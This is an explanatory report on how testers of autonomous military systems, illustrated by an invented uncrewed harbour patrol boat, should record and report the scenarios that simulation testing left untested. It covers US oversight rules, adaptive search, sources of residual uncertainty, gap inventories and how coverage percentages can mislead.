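# Reporting what simulation tests of autonomous military systems did not cover

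## Test reports, scenario search and what can be left out

In operational testing, military users try out a new system under conditions close to combat, before the armed forces buy it in quantity or send it to units. In the United States, officials use the test report when they decide whether to field the system. Autonomous systems, meaning weapons and vehicles that sense their surroundings and choose some of their own actions, are hard to test this way. Small changes in weather, targets or software can change their behaviour, and live trials cost too much for testers to try many combinations. So testers use simulation, which can run thousands of encounters. Even thousands can leave most combinations untried, so the report's writers have to explain which conditions nobody tested and what might still go wrong in them.

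### Who tests, who reports and who decides

Contractors and government engineers run developmental testing to get feedback on a design before production begins, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. These tests mainly check whether the system meets its technical specifications. Operational testing checks whether ordinary service members can accomplish a mission with the system in the places where they would use it. Title 10 of the United States Code defines operational testing as a "field test, under realistic combat conditions", so simulation can supplement an operational test but does not by itself amount to one.

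The Air Force traditionally put aircraft through developmental testing and then operational testing, and a system that failed operationally went back to the engineers. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) concluded that this clear division, which had worked for most Air Force weapons over 70 years, fails for artificial intelligence. Developers have to keep retraining an AI model as conditions change, so operational testers never receive a finished design.

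The Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force each have an operational test agency, which plans, runs and reports operational tests. Under the Department of Defense instruction *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the agency reports directly to the chief of its service, not to the programme manager, who is responsible for the system's cost, schedule and performance. When a simulation supports a judgement of effectiveness or suitability, the agency also handles accreditation, the official decision that the simulation may serve a stated purpose. For a Navy vessel the agency is the Operational Test and Evaluation Force, the service's only independent operational test command. Its departing director, Robin Locksley, said its aim was to "prevent discovery in combat", meaning to avoid learning about a fault for the first time when an enemy is present (DVIDS,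 *Operational Test and Evaluation Force hold Change of Office Ceremony*).

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, which also refers to the Director's office) sits above the service agencies and is the Secretary of Defense's principal adviser on operational testing. For programmes on its oversight list, DOT&E approves the test plan before testing starts, analyses the data separately from the service agency, and judges test adequacy, meaning whether the testing was enough to support an evaluation of the system. It then sends its own report to the Secretary's office, the Joint Staff, the services, the congressional defense committees and the milestone decision authority.

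This last person, the decision authority, weighs the testers' evidence and decides whether a programme moves to its next phase. The Department of Defense tells its senior acquisition official, when acting in that role, to consider test reports as information about risk, so a programme can go ahead despite a bad report. Congress is involved through the budget. *Operational Test & Evaluation Considerations for Emerging Technologies*, a slide deck from Schmidt's time as Director, names four congressional panels in its chart of DOT&E's surroundings: the Armed Services Committee of each chamber and the defense side of each Appropriations Committee.

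Much of this has changed since 2025. In May of that year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30, and by September it had 45, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Its oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, though some left for ordinary reasons such as cancellation or the end of testing. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route to fielding. DOT&E staff told the auditors for GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching units with undocumented shortfalls. Military Times points out that GAO did not confirm any case of this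 happening.

The decision-makers are also changing. In November 2025 Hegseth announced a new post, the portfolio acquisition executive, to whom programme managers would answer directly. Lopez (2026), in *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*, quotes him calling each holder "the single accountable official". AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026) records that the Air Force converted its existing programme executive officers to the new post in July 2026, under a memorandum that also delegates milestone decision authority. Anyone drafting a statement of test gaps should therefore check who holds that authority for the programme, since an organization chart from 2024 may well be wrong. The overhaul also includes a plan to "Reduce Test Oversight", which the *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of the Department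 of War (the Pentagon's current name for the Department of Defense) presents as fewer test managers and more people running tests.

Readers now need a Pentagon access card to view DOT&E's annual reports on its website, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A defense official justified the change by saying that adversaries could use AI tools to build profiles of American vulnerabilities. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026), a watchdog group, keeps a public archive of the annual reports and oversight lists.

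### Effective, suitable, survivable

DOT&E and the service agencies organize their verdicts around a few terms that the Department of Defense defines. A system is operationally effective to the degree that a unit equipped with it can carry out its missions, including when an enemy interferes and when civilian and military traffic crowds the airwaves. Because the definition concerns the unit, a good sensor may still earn a poor rating if its crew cannot interpret its output. Suitability covers whether the unit can keep the system working in the field, and includes reliability, maintenance, safety, training and supply. Survivability is the degree to which the system and its users can survive an attack, such as a missile or malicious code, and resume the mission. For weapons, evaluators also assess lethality, the ability to destroy or disable the target.

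A system can be effective but unsuitable. A patrol boat that identifies every intruder but breaks down every second night is effective while it runs but unsuitable overall. Simulated encounters at sea mostly provide evidence of effectiveness, and showing that the engine lasts would require a different kind of evidence.

### An invented patrol boat

From here on, this report uses an invented example in which the Navy wants an uncrewed patrol boat to guard the approach to a harbour. The boat must detect any craft that approaches, identify it, follow it at a safe distance and alert a human supervisor ashore. The testers list 12 factors that could affect how well the boat does this.

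| Factor | Values in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Sea state | calm, slight, moderate |
| Visibility | clear, haze, fog |
| Light | day, dusk, night |
| Other traffic | none, sparse, dense |
| Type of approaching craft | dinghy, speedboat, fishing boat |
| Speed of approaching craft | slow, medium, fast |
| Direction of approach | ahead, abeam, astern |
| Behaviour of approaching craft | holds course, turns away, closes in |
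| Patrol boat's own speed | slow, medium, fast |
| Radio link to supervisor | full, weak, lost |
| GPS jamming | off |
| Sensor software | one build |

The testers vary ten factors at three levels each. They keep GPS jamming off and use a single build of the sensor software in every run. They also exclude sea states above moderate. Within these limits, they make 8,000 adaptive runs and then simulate 2,000 independent encounters drawn at random from the mission profile.

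The scenario space is the set of all combinations of conditions in which the boat might have to work. It includes heavy seas, jammed GPS and next year's software, whether or not anyone simulates them. The tested domain is the part from which the testers drew their runs. Here it has 59,049 combinations (3 to the tenth power), so 10,000 runs can cover at most about a sixth of them.

Failures seldom occur in isolation in such a space. If the boat loses track of a dinghy in fog and dense traffic, it will probably do so by day or night, and from ahead or astern. A failure region is a connected set of scenarios in which the system fails in the same way. A single test run anywhere in the region can alert testers to it, and they can then map its edges. If no run falls inside the region, the test record may contain no evidence of it.

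How much a region matters depends partly on how often the boat would enter it. The mission profile states how likely the testers expect each condition to be in use. If it puts fog at one encounter in 20, a failure region that needs fog carries little weight, however many of the 59,049 combinations it takes up. If the boat moves to a foggier harbour, the same region carries more weight. A profile is always a forecast of intended use, and an enemy who learns of the weakness has good reason to wait for fog.

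### Why a search can go quiet

If failures are rare, the boat will succeed in most scenarios that testers pick at random. Adaptive search addresses this by using earlier results to choose the next scenario. In a typical version, the testers first run a varied set of scenarios and score each run by how close it came to failure, for example by the smallest gap between the patrol boat and another vessel. A statistical model then predicts the scores for scenarios that have not yet been run. The software runs a scenario whose predicted score is bad or very uncertain, updates the model with the result, and repeats the process.

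Adaptive search can find far more failures per run than random choice would. But because the software favors encounters likely to cause failures, the share of failures among the 8,000 adaptive runs cannot be used to estimate how often the boat would fail in service. The testers therefore add 2,000 encounters chosen without using earlier results.

A search that has stopped turning up new failures may have found them all, or it may have missed some. Suppose the early runs reveal the fog-and-traffic failure. The score worsens steadily as the fog thickens, which guides the search towards that region, and it may spend thousands of runs tracing the region's edges. Suppose also that at dusk, in a slight sea, the identification software mistakes a fast dinghy coming from astern for a fishing boat. The label changes abruptly, so every neighbouring scenario still goes smoothly, with wide gaps between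 vessels. The scores therefore give no sign of this second region, and a model that has learned from the smooth results nearby will predict another smooth result there with some confidence.

The log would look much the same whether the search had found every failure region or missed some, with a burst of failures followed by a long run of successes. Testers can restart the search from other points, change the score, or check the results with random encounters, which do not depend on the search's predictions. These steps make it more likely that testers will find any remaining failures, but they do not on their own justify a completeness claim, which is a statement that no failure region above a given size or probability remains unfound. Testers also need an argument that the search would have found such a region if one existed.

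### Four sources of residual uncertainty

Residual uncertainty is what remains unknown about failures after testing ends. It has four sources, which people easily confuse because each results in a report with no failures. The sources need different remedies, and more runs of the same kind directly help with only one of them.

Some conditions are outside the test. In the patrol-boat case these include GPS jamming, high sea states and every software build but one. Runs inside the tested domain, however many there are, cannot provide direct evidence about these conditions. Testers may have good reasons to exclude a condition, such as the lack of a usable wave model, but that does not reduce the risk. The untested conditions also increase after the test, because each software update moves the boat further from the version that the testers examined. The Department of Defense therefore wants test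 organizations to re-examine data they have already accepted when later changes may have affected it. Other conditions are left out without anyone choosing to exclude them. For example, the 12 factors do not include smoke from a burning ship or a sea full of floating debris. Some of the conditions missing from an AI model's training data will also be missing from the test plan, and the National Academies committee called it a certainty that models in service will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways.

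Other scenarios were inside the tested domain, but by chance no run sampled them. The patrol-boat test leaves at least 49,049 such combinations. This is the gap that further runs can reduce, and the one that statistical methods handle best, provided the testers know how they chose their samples. If the simulator offers only "haze" and "fog", however, no run could have tested visibility between the two. Such intermediate values belong with the excluded conditions unless the testers can show that performance changes evenly from one level to the next.

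A simulation run can also contain a failure but be scored as a success. Suppose the boat mistakes a fishing boat for a hostile speedboat, but the fishing boat happens to turn away before the error has any consequence. A scoring rule that checks only distances and lost contacts will record a good run. The adaptive search uses the same rule, so the error will not lead it back to similar scenarios. One safeguard is the data authentication group, a panel that the Department of Defense describes as checking test data for completeness and accuracy and analysing anomalies in the system, the instruments and the simulation results. Such a group is more likely to catch a failure in a run that looks odd than in one where the boat did the wrong thing smoothly. Rescoring the stored runs under a better rule may reveal some of these failures without new simulations, if the testers recorded enough detail.

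Finally, the simulator may misrepresent the real world. Validation determines how accurately a model represents reality for its intended use, and the Department of Defense requires the analysis to cover both statistical and systematic uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from the limited number of runs and shrinks as testers add more. Systematic uncertainty comes from faults that all the runs share. If simulated waves return a cleaner radar echo than real ones do, the boat will detect dinghies in the simulator that it would miss at sea, and another 10,000 runs would repeat the error. A simulator fault can also cause failures that wouldn't happen at sea. To find out which kind of error they have, testers need measurements from real water, and those taken in a moderate sea may be a poor guide to a high one. Accreditation is limited in the same way, because the operational test agency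 grants it for a particular evaluation in a particular part of the system's operating range.

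## What law and policy require a report to disclose

Congress and the Pentagon both regulate operational test reports, and their rules determine which parts of a statement of test gaps are compulsory. Title 10 has the most authority, followed by a Department of Defense instruction that binds the whole department and a manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A 2025 guidebook is only advisory. The instruction and the manual took effect on 9 December 2024, and the paragraph numbers below refer to those editions. The Pentagon has reorganized testing and acquisition since then, so drafters should check for later revisions before quoting them.

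### Title 10 of the United States Code

Section 139 establishes the office of the Director, and section 4171 governs the operational testing of major defence programmes. Together they require the Director to give an opinion on whether such a programme was adequately tested. They also bar the services from meeting the operational test requirement with computer modelling or simulation alone, so if the patrol boat belonged to a major programme, its 10,000 simulated encounters could not replace trials at sea.

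The Director must give the opinion before the services buy in quantity. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) bars a major programme from going beyond low-rate initial production (the small first batches) until the Director has reported on the initial operational test. Even a critical report meets this condition. The opinion also concerns the testing as a whole, so in principle the Director could give it in one sentence without naming any conditions the testers left out. The duty to describe gaps comes from the instruction.

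### The instruction on operational testing

In paragraph 4.5, the Department of Defense requires the operational test agency to report the test conditions, data collection methods, test limitations, data, simulation results, evaluation and actionable recommendations. Where applicable, the agency also includes lessons learned and areas to investigate in a later test. The report must be ready in time for the decision it supports.

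Stating limitations is therefore compulsory, but the paragraph does not explain how to write them. Paragraph 4.1, on planning, gives a little more guidance. It requires every test plan and simulation plan to set out its limitations and "their projected effect on evaluation objectives". The patrol boat's plan might record that GPS jamming stays off, so the test cannot show whether the boat keeps to its patrol area when it loses satellite navigation. A decision-maker learns from this which question the test will leave open, but the agency does not have to state how often jamming would defeat the boat or how bad the result would be.

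Whether an omission counts as a limitation depends on what the test should have included. Paragraph 3.3 requires an operational evaluation to cover the full range of natural and man-made environments, including relevant extremes, and the threats that the Department of Defense expects during the programme's life. If the Navy expects heavy seas or jamming at the harbour, a test without them does not meet that standard. Live trials may cover the missing conditions. If they don't, the report should list the omission as a limitation, even when the testers had a good reason for it.

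Some gaps appear only after testing begins. Suppose a storage fault destroys the data from 300 required runs in which the boat had lost its radio link. Under paragraph 4.3, the test is incomplete unless DOT&E waives the requirement for those data. A test lead who changes the plan midway must record and sign the change. If the programme is on the oversight list, DOT&E must also agree to it. The Department of Defense also requires the stored data to include a note of any departure from the agreed plan. But the list of report contents has no separate heading for waivers or departures. A reviewer who suspects that the limitations section is too short can compare it with the signed changes and the notes attached to the data.

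The required contents of DOT&E's own report depend on the decision it supports. For an interim decision, the Department of Defense requires a summary of test adequacy, preliminary verdicts on the system and an evaluation of the risk to the next test phase, the programme, the troops and their operations. For a production or fielding decision, it requires the adequacy summary, verdicts and recommendations, but not a risk evaluation. This omission is odd because crews bear any remaining risk once the system is fielded. Under paragraph 4.4, the service's test agency must still evaluate the risk to troops before fielding, so the analysis should exist. The Director may include it in the report, and a decision authority can request it from the agency if it is missing.

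Reporting a gap does not guarantee that it will be tested later. Follow-on operational testing examines a system again after its design, mission or threats change, but it does not apply to programmes on the middle tier of acquisition or the urgent capability route. Urgent programmes must instead plan an assessment after deployment. A recommendation such as "Recommend further testing in heavy seas" is therefore weak unless the drafter can name the event where that testing will happen.

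### The manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems

The instruction refers testers of AI-enabled systems to a manual numbered 5000.97, but the manual the Director approved for these systems on the same day is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), so a report should cite that number. The manual covers systems whose decision rules come from patterns in training data. Their performance often depends on operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate, so it is risky to assume that a good result in haze will carry over to fog.

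Paragraph 4.3 has the most demanding language in these documents. It requires testers to define the operational space, collect evidence and develop a rationale for the system's performance "across the full space". If no runs included GPS jamming, the rationale has to go beyond listing that limitation and give grounds for expecting the patrol boat to do well or badly under jamming, such as a sea trial in which the crew switched off the GPS receiver. Testers without such grounds have no rationale for that part of the space and should say so.

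The testers define the full space themselves, which is a weakness. If they define it as a harbour with no jamming and at most moderate seas, the full space shrinks to the tested domain and the rationale looks complete. The instruction's standard of all expected environments and threats ought to prevent this. A reviewer can check by comparing the testers' definition with the Navy's account of how it plans to use the boat.

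The Department of Defense also requires the test agency to define criteria for test adequacy, and paragraph 3.3 gives two examples. One is the diversity of the test data, which the agency measures by how similar they are to the model's training data. If the boat's identification software trained on photographs of fishing boats taken at noon, testing it on another thousand such photographs would add little. But test data can differ greatly from the training data and still not resemble conditions in the harbour. The agency can address this with the second example, which is whether the test data include combinations of features that occur in the operational environment.

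Neither criterion has a pass mark, and tests with a high score can still miss failures. The ten factors that vary in the patrol-boat simulation produce 405 pairs of values (45 pairs of factors with nine combinations each), and a few dozen well-chosen runs can include every pair. The mislabelling of the dinghy in the previous section required five conditions together: dusk, a slight sea, a dinghy, high speed and an approach from astern. A test could score 100 percent on pairs without including that combination of five. A report that calls the testing adequate should therefore give the criterion and the score next to that verdict.

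The drafter can also draw on the rules about data. Operational testers must keep an independent test set that shares no items with the training data and that the developers never see. It must contain both familiar examples and examples unlike those in the training data, which for the patrol boat might include jet skis. The results provide some evidence about unfamiliar conditions, but only those that somebody thought to include. The Department of Defense also requires documentation of each dataset's limitations and a "model card", a short document that describes what a trained model is for, how well it performs and where it falls short. Testers must also record unexpected outcomes in the operational environment. If the developers already know that the software struggles with low sun, both the model card and the test report should mention it.

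The manual's paragraph on reporting is a single sentence that refers testers back to the instruction and to DoDM 5000.96, which covers software. The agency must develop a rationale for the full space, but the manual does not expressly require the report to include it. Arguably, the "evaluation" that the instruction requires includes the rationale. In practice, a decision authority who receives only a verdict can ask to see the rationale, since the agency should already have one.

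Some of the most difficult systems are outside the manual, which does not apply to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a reward), generative AI or "other advanced types of AI". The Department of Defense concentrated on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because it considered test procedures most mature there. It promised to update the manual once procedures for the excluded types mature. Test plans must nevertheless allow for "hallucinations", which the glossary defines as a fault in generated content, although generative AI is excluded. The manual could also cover only part of a single vessel. If the patrol boat's identification software learned from labelled images and its steering software learned by trial and error in a simulator, only the identification software would clearly be within the manual. The instruction would still apply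 to the whole boat, so the report would still have to include the boat's limitations, but the duty to explain performance across the full space might not extend to the steering.

### The guidebook for developmental testers

In September 2025 the Pentagon's research and engineering office published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*. Its main readers are government test teams, and it states that it "is not a directive". The executive summary says that opaque software and AI components "lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios". The guidebook estimates that weather, terrain, clutter, threats and friendly forces could easily combine in billions or trillions of ways, far more than the patrol boat's 59,049 combinations. It also warns that people will overestimate a system tested only in ideal conditions.

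The Department of Defense recommends documenting every relevant input and output, and taking account of the constraints on what testers can vary or randomize. The patrol boat's table of 12 factors is such a list of inputs. Two of the factors never changed during testing, and their rows show that jamming and later software builds went untested. A table of only the ten factors that varied would hide both gaps. For each failure, testers should record the cause and the steps needed to reproduce it, and they should regularly review the collected failures for patterns.

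The guidebook also recommends an assurance case, a structured argument that ties each claim about a system to evidence. The team might start from the claim that the patrol boat correctly identifies approaching craft and break it into smaller claims about fog, night and speed. It then documents "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false, and answers each with a counterargument or a mitigating factor. For example, the adaptive search could have missed labelling errors, and the team might answer that it rescored all 10,000 stored runs to look for them. Documenting defeaters is useful because the team has to describe failures it has not seen, but it works only for failures that somebody can imagine. The Department of Defense also concedes that overall confidence in an assurance case is hard to assess.

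Some of the other advice could create gaps in the record if testers follow it carelessly. The Department of Defense suggests running large batches of cheap simulations first and using the results to narrow the conditions for slower, more realistic tests. The team drops conditions in which the system is already known to fail or to succeed easily, because testing them further would yield little new evidence. This is a sensible way to spend money, but if the final report covers only the realistic tests, readers will not learn which conditions the team dropped or that it dropped them solely because of a cheap simulation. The drafter should keep a list of the dropped conditions and include it in the report.

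The guidebook is also inconsistent about how complete testing can be. The section on the overall test process says that the number of possible interactions "effectively prohibits comprehensive system testing". The section on modelling says that simulation ensures comprehensive testing that can address "all operational conditions and edge cases". A contractor could quote the second passage to support a claim that its testing was complete. The first passage is the safer guide, because a simulator can vary only the conditions that somebody built into it.

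### Whether anyone must estimate the failures not found

None of these documents expressly requires an estimate of the failure regions that testing missed, but several provisions call for figures or statistical analysis.

| Provision | What testers should quantify or analyse | Bearing on failures not found |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense instruction, 3.1 | Risk to programmes, troops and operations, "where possible" | Broad enough to include them, but does not mention them |
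| Department of Defense instruction, 3.6 | Uncertainty in simulation results | Mainly concerns how far to trust the results |
| Department of Defense instruction, 4.4 | Risk to troops and operations before fielding, using suitable statistical techniques | Could include them; prescribes no particular figure |
| Department of Defense manual, 3.2 | How well a growing independent test set represents the operational space | Concerns the sample; optional |
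| Department of Defense guidebook, 5.6 | Trends in failures and wrong decisions over time | Predicts future performance from past results; advisory |

The guidebook's trend method plots a measure such as the number of wrong decisions in each round of testing, then fits a curve to predict when the system will be good enough. The Department of Defense acknowledges that most such models do not account for changes in the environment. A curve fitted to results from calm and moderate seas would therefore be a poor guide to performance in heavy seas.

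The phrase "where possible" in the instruction can be read in two ways. On a strict reading, undiscovered failures are a risk to troops, so the agency must quantify them if it can. It can do so at least partly for the patrol boat, because the 2,000 random encounters allow it to calculate an upper limit on how often the simulated boat would fail within the tested domain. Leaving that figure out would therefore breach the instruction. On a lenient reading, paragraph 3.1 sets general aims for testing, while paragraph 4.5 governs the report and requires it to state only limitations. Under either reading, the report would have no figure for GPS jamming. The Department of Defense text supports the lenient reading slightly better, since a duty to quantify failures would naturally appear in the paragraph on report contents. An agency short of time will probably prefer that reading too.

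An agency can avoid the argument by putting the estimate in the test plan. The Department of Defense requires each plan to list the data and simulation results that the test must deliver, and the agency must meet every requirement in an approved plan by the end of the test event unless DOT&E agrees to a change. If the patrol boat's plan calls for an upper limit on the failure rate within the tested domain and a written rationale for each condition outside it, the agency must provide both. DOT&E can insist that the plan include these items when it approves the plan for a programme on its oversight list. Now that the list is shorter, many drafters will have to persuade their own agency to include them.

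## Listing what the tests did not cover

A decision authority can weigh an untested condition only if somebody has written it down. A gap inventory is a dated list of the conditions in which the system may have to operate but was not tested. The Department of Defense instruction prescribes no format for one, so each agency must devise its own. Coverage measures, which count or map the scenarios tested, help testers fill in the inventory. They can also mislead, because the same runs can score almost 100 percent or about 3 percent, depending on what the testers count.

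### Keeping a gap inventory

Testers start the inventory before the first run by writing down the intended scenario space, based on the Navy's account of where and how it will use the boat. They sign and date the result. Engineers who test driverless cars start from a similar document, the operational design domain, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes as the boundaries within which a system has to work properly, such as limits on weather, geography and time of day. Nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, as the same paper notes, so the document has to describe factors and ranges instead of single scenarios. The Navy's list should also be wider than the designers' list, because a car may be able to pull over at the edge of its domain, but a patrol boat can meet jamming even if its designers did not allow for it.

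Once testing begins, the team adds an entry whenever it holds a factor at one value, narrows a range, rules out a combination or discards a run. In each entry, the team gives the reason, estimates the share of expected use that the gap represents and names the person who accepted the gap. The finished inventory for the fictional patrol boat might contain these invented entries.

| Gap | How it arose | Reason | Share of expected use | Accepted by |
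|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS jamming | Factor held fixed | No model of how jamming affects this receiver | Unknown; an enemy decides | Fleet commander |
| Sensor software after the tested build | Factor held fixed | Later builds did not exist yet | All use after the first update | Programme manager |
| Seas above moderate | Range cut short | No usable wave model | 6% of patrol hours, from wave records | Fleet commander |
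| Visibility between haze and fog | Range reduced to three settings | Simulator has no others | 3% of patrol hours, from weather records | Test director |
| Combinations ruled out | None | | | |
| 60 extra runs that crashed | Runs discarded | Simulator failed in dense traffic | Dense traffic is 10% of encounters | Test director |

The reason given for each gap should be specific enough for somebody to act on. A reader who sees "no usable wave model" knows what the Navy would have to buy to close the gap, but "out of scope" only repeats that the gap exists. The row for combinations ruled out matters because without it a reader cannot tell whether the testers ruled out nothing or forgot to record what they ruled out.

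The shares come from the mission profile where good data supports it, such as years of wave records. Where the testers have only a guess, they should label it as one, and for jamming they should write "unknown", since readers could mistake a blank cell for zero. Readers should not add the shares together, because high seas and in-between visibility may occur in the same hours. The two gaps together therefore account for between 6 and 9 percent of patrol hours. These figures describe how often the boat would enter untested conditions, and how often it would fail there requires a separate estimate.

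Discarded runs are the entry testers are most likely to leave out, because a crashed run seems like a nuisance rather than a gap in coverage. But the simulator may crash most often in the busiest scenes, which are also hard for the boat. If so, replacing each crashed run with a new random one gives dense traffic less weight than it has in the mission profile. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for scoring simulated driving tests, labels each run with its setting, its type of failure, and whether its outcome is admissible as test evidence. Testers can use labels like these to count the discarded runs under each condition and see whether they cluster.

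The last column should name someone with authority over the consequences. A test director can reasonably accept 60 crashed runs, but the commander whose sailors will rely on the boat should decide whether to accept that nobody knows what it does in a high sea.

### Counting combinations

Combinatorial coverage is the share of all t-factor combinations of values that appear in at least one run. The testers choose t. If t is 2, they check whether fog ever occurred with dense traffic, night with a weak radio link, and so on for all 405 pairs. The formula in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) is |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|, where Dᵗ is the set of t-way combinations that appear in the data and Uᵗ is the set of all valid ones.

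Coverage of small combinations rises quickly because each run sets all ten factors and so covers 45 pairs at once. If the three values of each factor are equally likely, a random run contains any particular t-factor combination with probability 1/3ᵗ, and n independent runs cover, on average, a share 1 − (1 − 1/3ᵗ)ⁿ of these combinations. The results for 2,000 random runs are as follows.

| Factors taken together (t) | Possible combinations | Expected share covered | Expected number missed |
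|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 405 | practically 100% | none |
| 4 | 17,010 | practically 100% | none |
| 5 | 61,236 | 99.97% | 16 |
| 6 | 153,090 | 93.6% | about 9,800 |
| 7 | 262,440 | 59.9% | about 105,000 |
| 8 | 295,245 | 26.3% | about 218,000 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 3.3% | about 57,100 |

The relevant row depends on how many conditions must coincide before the boat fails, which testers do not know in advance. The failure involving the mislabelled dinghy requires five. If all combinations of conditions are equally likely, 2,000 runs would include those five together about eight times. The same number of runs would probably miss a failure that required eight conditions.

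The usual argument for testing combinations of no more than six settings comes from Kuhn and colleagues, who analysed fault reports from several software projects. According to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026), they found that tests of all pairs could detect over 70 percent of the faults, and tests of all triples about 90 percent. A similar study found that testing every combination of six exposed nearly all faults. These were faults in conventional software, where a programmer writes explicit conditions that usually involve a few settings each. An image classifier combines thousands of pixel values in every decision, so these results give little reason to assume that its failures also depend on six or fewer settings.

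Qin and colleagues also tested whether coverage predicts how many faults a set of tests will find. They generated 295,624 sets of between 2 and 50 tests for eight open-source programs, including a component of the Linux operating system. Some programs contained artificial faults, and others had real ones that developers had already confirmed and fixed. On average, coverage accounted for about 59 percent of the variation in the number of faults found (a mean R² of 0.59), and three-factor coverage was generally the best predictor. R² ranged widely across the 32 test scenarios, from 0.95 in one for a text-search program to zero in one for a text editor. Some of the correlation probably reflects the size of the sets, since a set of 50 tests will tend to have higher coverage and detect more faults than a set of two. Coverage is therefore a reasonable guide for choosing between test sets, but a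 high score does not show that few faults remain.

### When some conditions are rare

The calculation for the patrol boat assumed equally likely values, but in any harbour some values are more common than others. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives the example of road tests, where randomly chosen routes are unlikely to cover roundabouts sufficiently. The same problem affects the boat's 2,000 random encounters, because the testers draw them from the mission profile. Suppose that dusk, dinghies, high speed and approaches from astern each occur in one encounter in ten, slight seas occur in one in three, and all five are independent. They then coincide in one encounter in 30,000, and the 2,000 runs have about a 6 percent chance of including that combination at least once.

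This failure is rare enough to matter little if the dinghies belong to people out fishing, but a smuggler who learned of the weakness could arrange all five conditions on purpose. Testers could add a second set of runs that gives every value equal weight and use it only for coverage, while still estimating failure rates from the mission-profile runs. The 8,000 adaptive runs also add to coverage, but the search concentrates on a few regions, so no simple formula predicts how much they add, and testers have to count the combinations in the log.

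Testers can use the same count to list the combinations that no run included, which may be the most practical use of the measure. With equal weights, they would expect 16 five-factor combinations to be missing, and at most 16 further runs would cover them all.

### One test, several true percentages

All the percentages in the coverage table come from the same 2,000 runs, and a report could truthfully quote any of them. "The simulation covered every combination of four factors" suggests that the testing was nearly complete. "94 percent of six-factor combinations" still sounds thorough but shows a gap. A reader who sees "26 percent of eight-factor combinations" will probably want more tests, and one who sees "3 percent of all combinations" may conclude that the testers had barely started. The low figures can mislead as much as the high ones. If a failure needs only fog and dense traffic, for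 instance, the testers can find it without running all 6,561 full combinations that contain both.

*Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2026) reports a coverage figure that is true but flattering. The study ran 1,024 simulated traffic scenarios and divided five parameters into bins: 7 for the car's speed, 5 for the pedestrian's or cyclist's speed, 8 for the angle of approach, 9 for the starting distance and 6 for the time of appearance. Every bin occurred in at least one run, so the paper reports "100% parameter space coverage". But no parameter had more than nine bins, so nine well-chosen runs could have produced the same score. The full grid has 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 combinations, and 1,024 runs can cover at most 6.8 percent of them. Weather and lighting also varied between runs, but the score does not include them.

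Chandra Shekar and Arab also reported that the runs included 87 percent of the combinations they had identified as critical. This figure is more useful to a decision-maker than the 100 percent, provided that somebody fixed the list before seeing which combinations the runs had reached.

The score depends on other choices besides t. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018) treats the neurons in one layer as factors that are either on or off. In its example, four neurons form six pairs, and each pair has four on-off patterns. The tests produce every pattern for four of the pairs and half the patterns for the other two. Counting only the complete pairs gives 4 out of 6, or about 67 percent, while counting patterns gives 20 out of 24, or about 83 percent. *WM-Cov* combines single-factor and pairwise coverage in one weighted score, so a reader needs more information to work out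 the pairwise figure. The choice of bins also affects the score. If the patrol boat's testers merged "calm" and "slight" into a single sea state, their coverage would rise without another run.

There is also no agreed threshold for enough coverage. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier researchers who complained that combinatorial methods lack a systematic way to determine what coverage is meaningful. A drafter can avoid most of the trouble by printing the whole table for several values of t, listing the factors and their values next to it, and giving counts as well as percentages. For example, "The runs missed about 9,800 of 153,090 six-factor combinations" is clumsy but hard to misread.

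### Measuring the distance to the emptiest point

Combinatorial coverage treats an untested scenario the same way whether the nearest run was almost identical or completely different. Distance-based coverage finds the point in the tested domain that is farthest from its nearest run and reports that distance. For the patrol boat, the simplest distance is the number of factors on which two scenarios differ.

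Each scenario has 201 combinations within two changes of it, counting the scenario itself, 20 that differ in one factor and 180 that differ in two. The chance that 2,000 equally likely runs all miss this group is (1 − 201/59,049)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0011. Testers would therefore expect about 64 of the 59,049 combinations to have no run within two changes. It is practically certain that every combination has a run within three changes, so the combinations farthest from any run differ from the nearest one in three factors. About half of all combinations either appeared in a run or differ from one in a single factor. This figure is much more encouraging than the 3 percent of combinations that were actually run, but both describe the same tests.

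Whether a run in a similar scenario is reassuring depends on the failure. A run in haze gives some warning of the tracking failure in fog, but runs in scenarios similar to those with the mislabelled dinghy give none. Each scenario in that failure region is one change away from 20 others. Ten of those are outside the region, and in all ten the boat labels the craft correctly.

The distance also depends on the chosen scale. If it is the number of factors that differ, a change from calm to moderate seas counts the same as a change from calm to slight seas. If the testers added jamming as an eleventh factor, a jammed scenario would differ by only one factor from an unjammed run with the same settings, even though jamming might alter everything the boat does. A short distance inside the tested domain therefore doesn't justify leaving a fixed factor out of the inventory.

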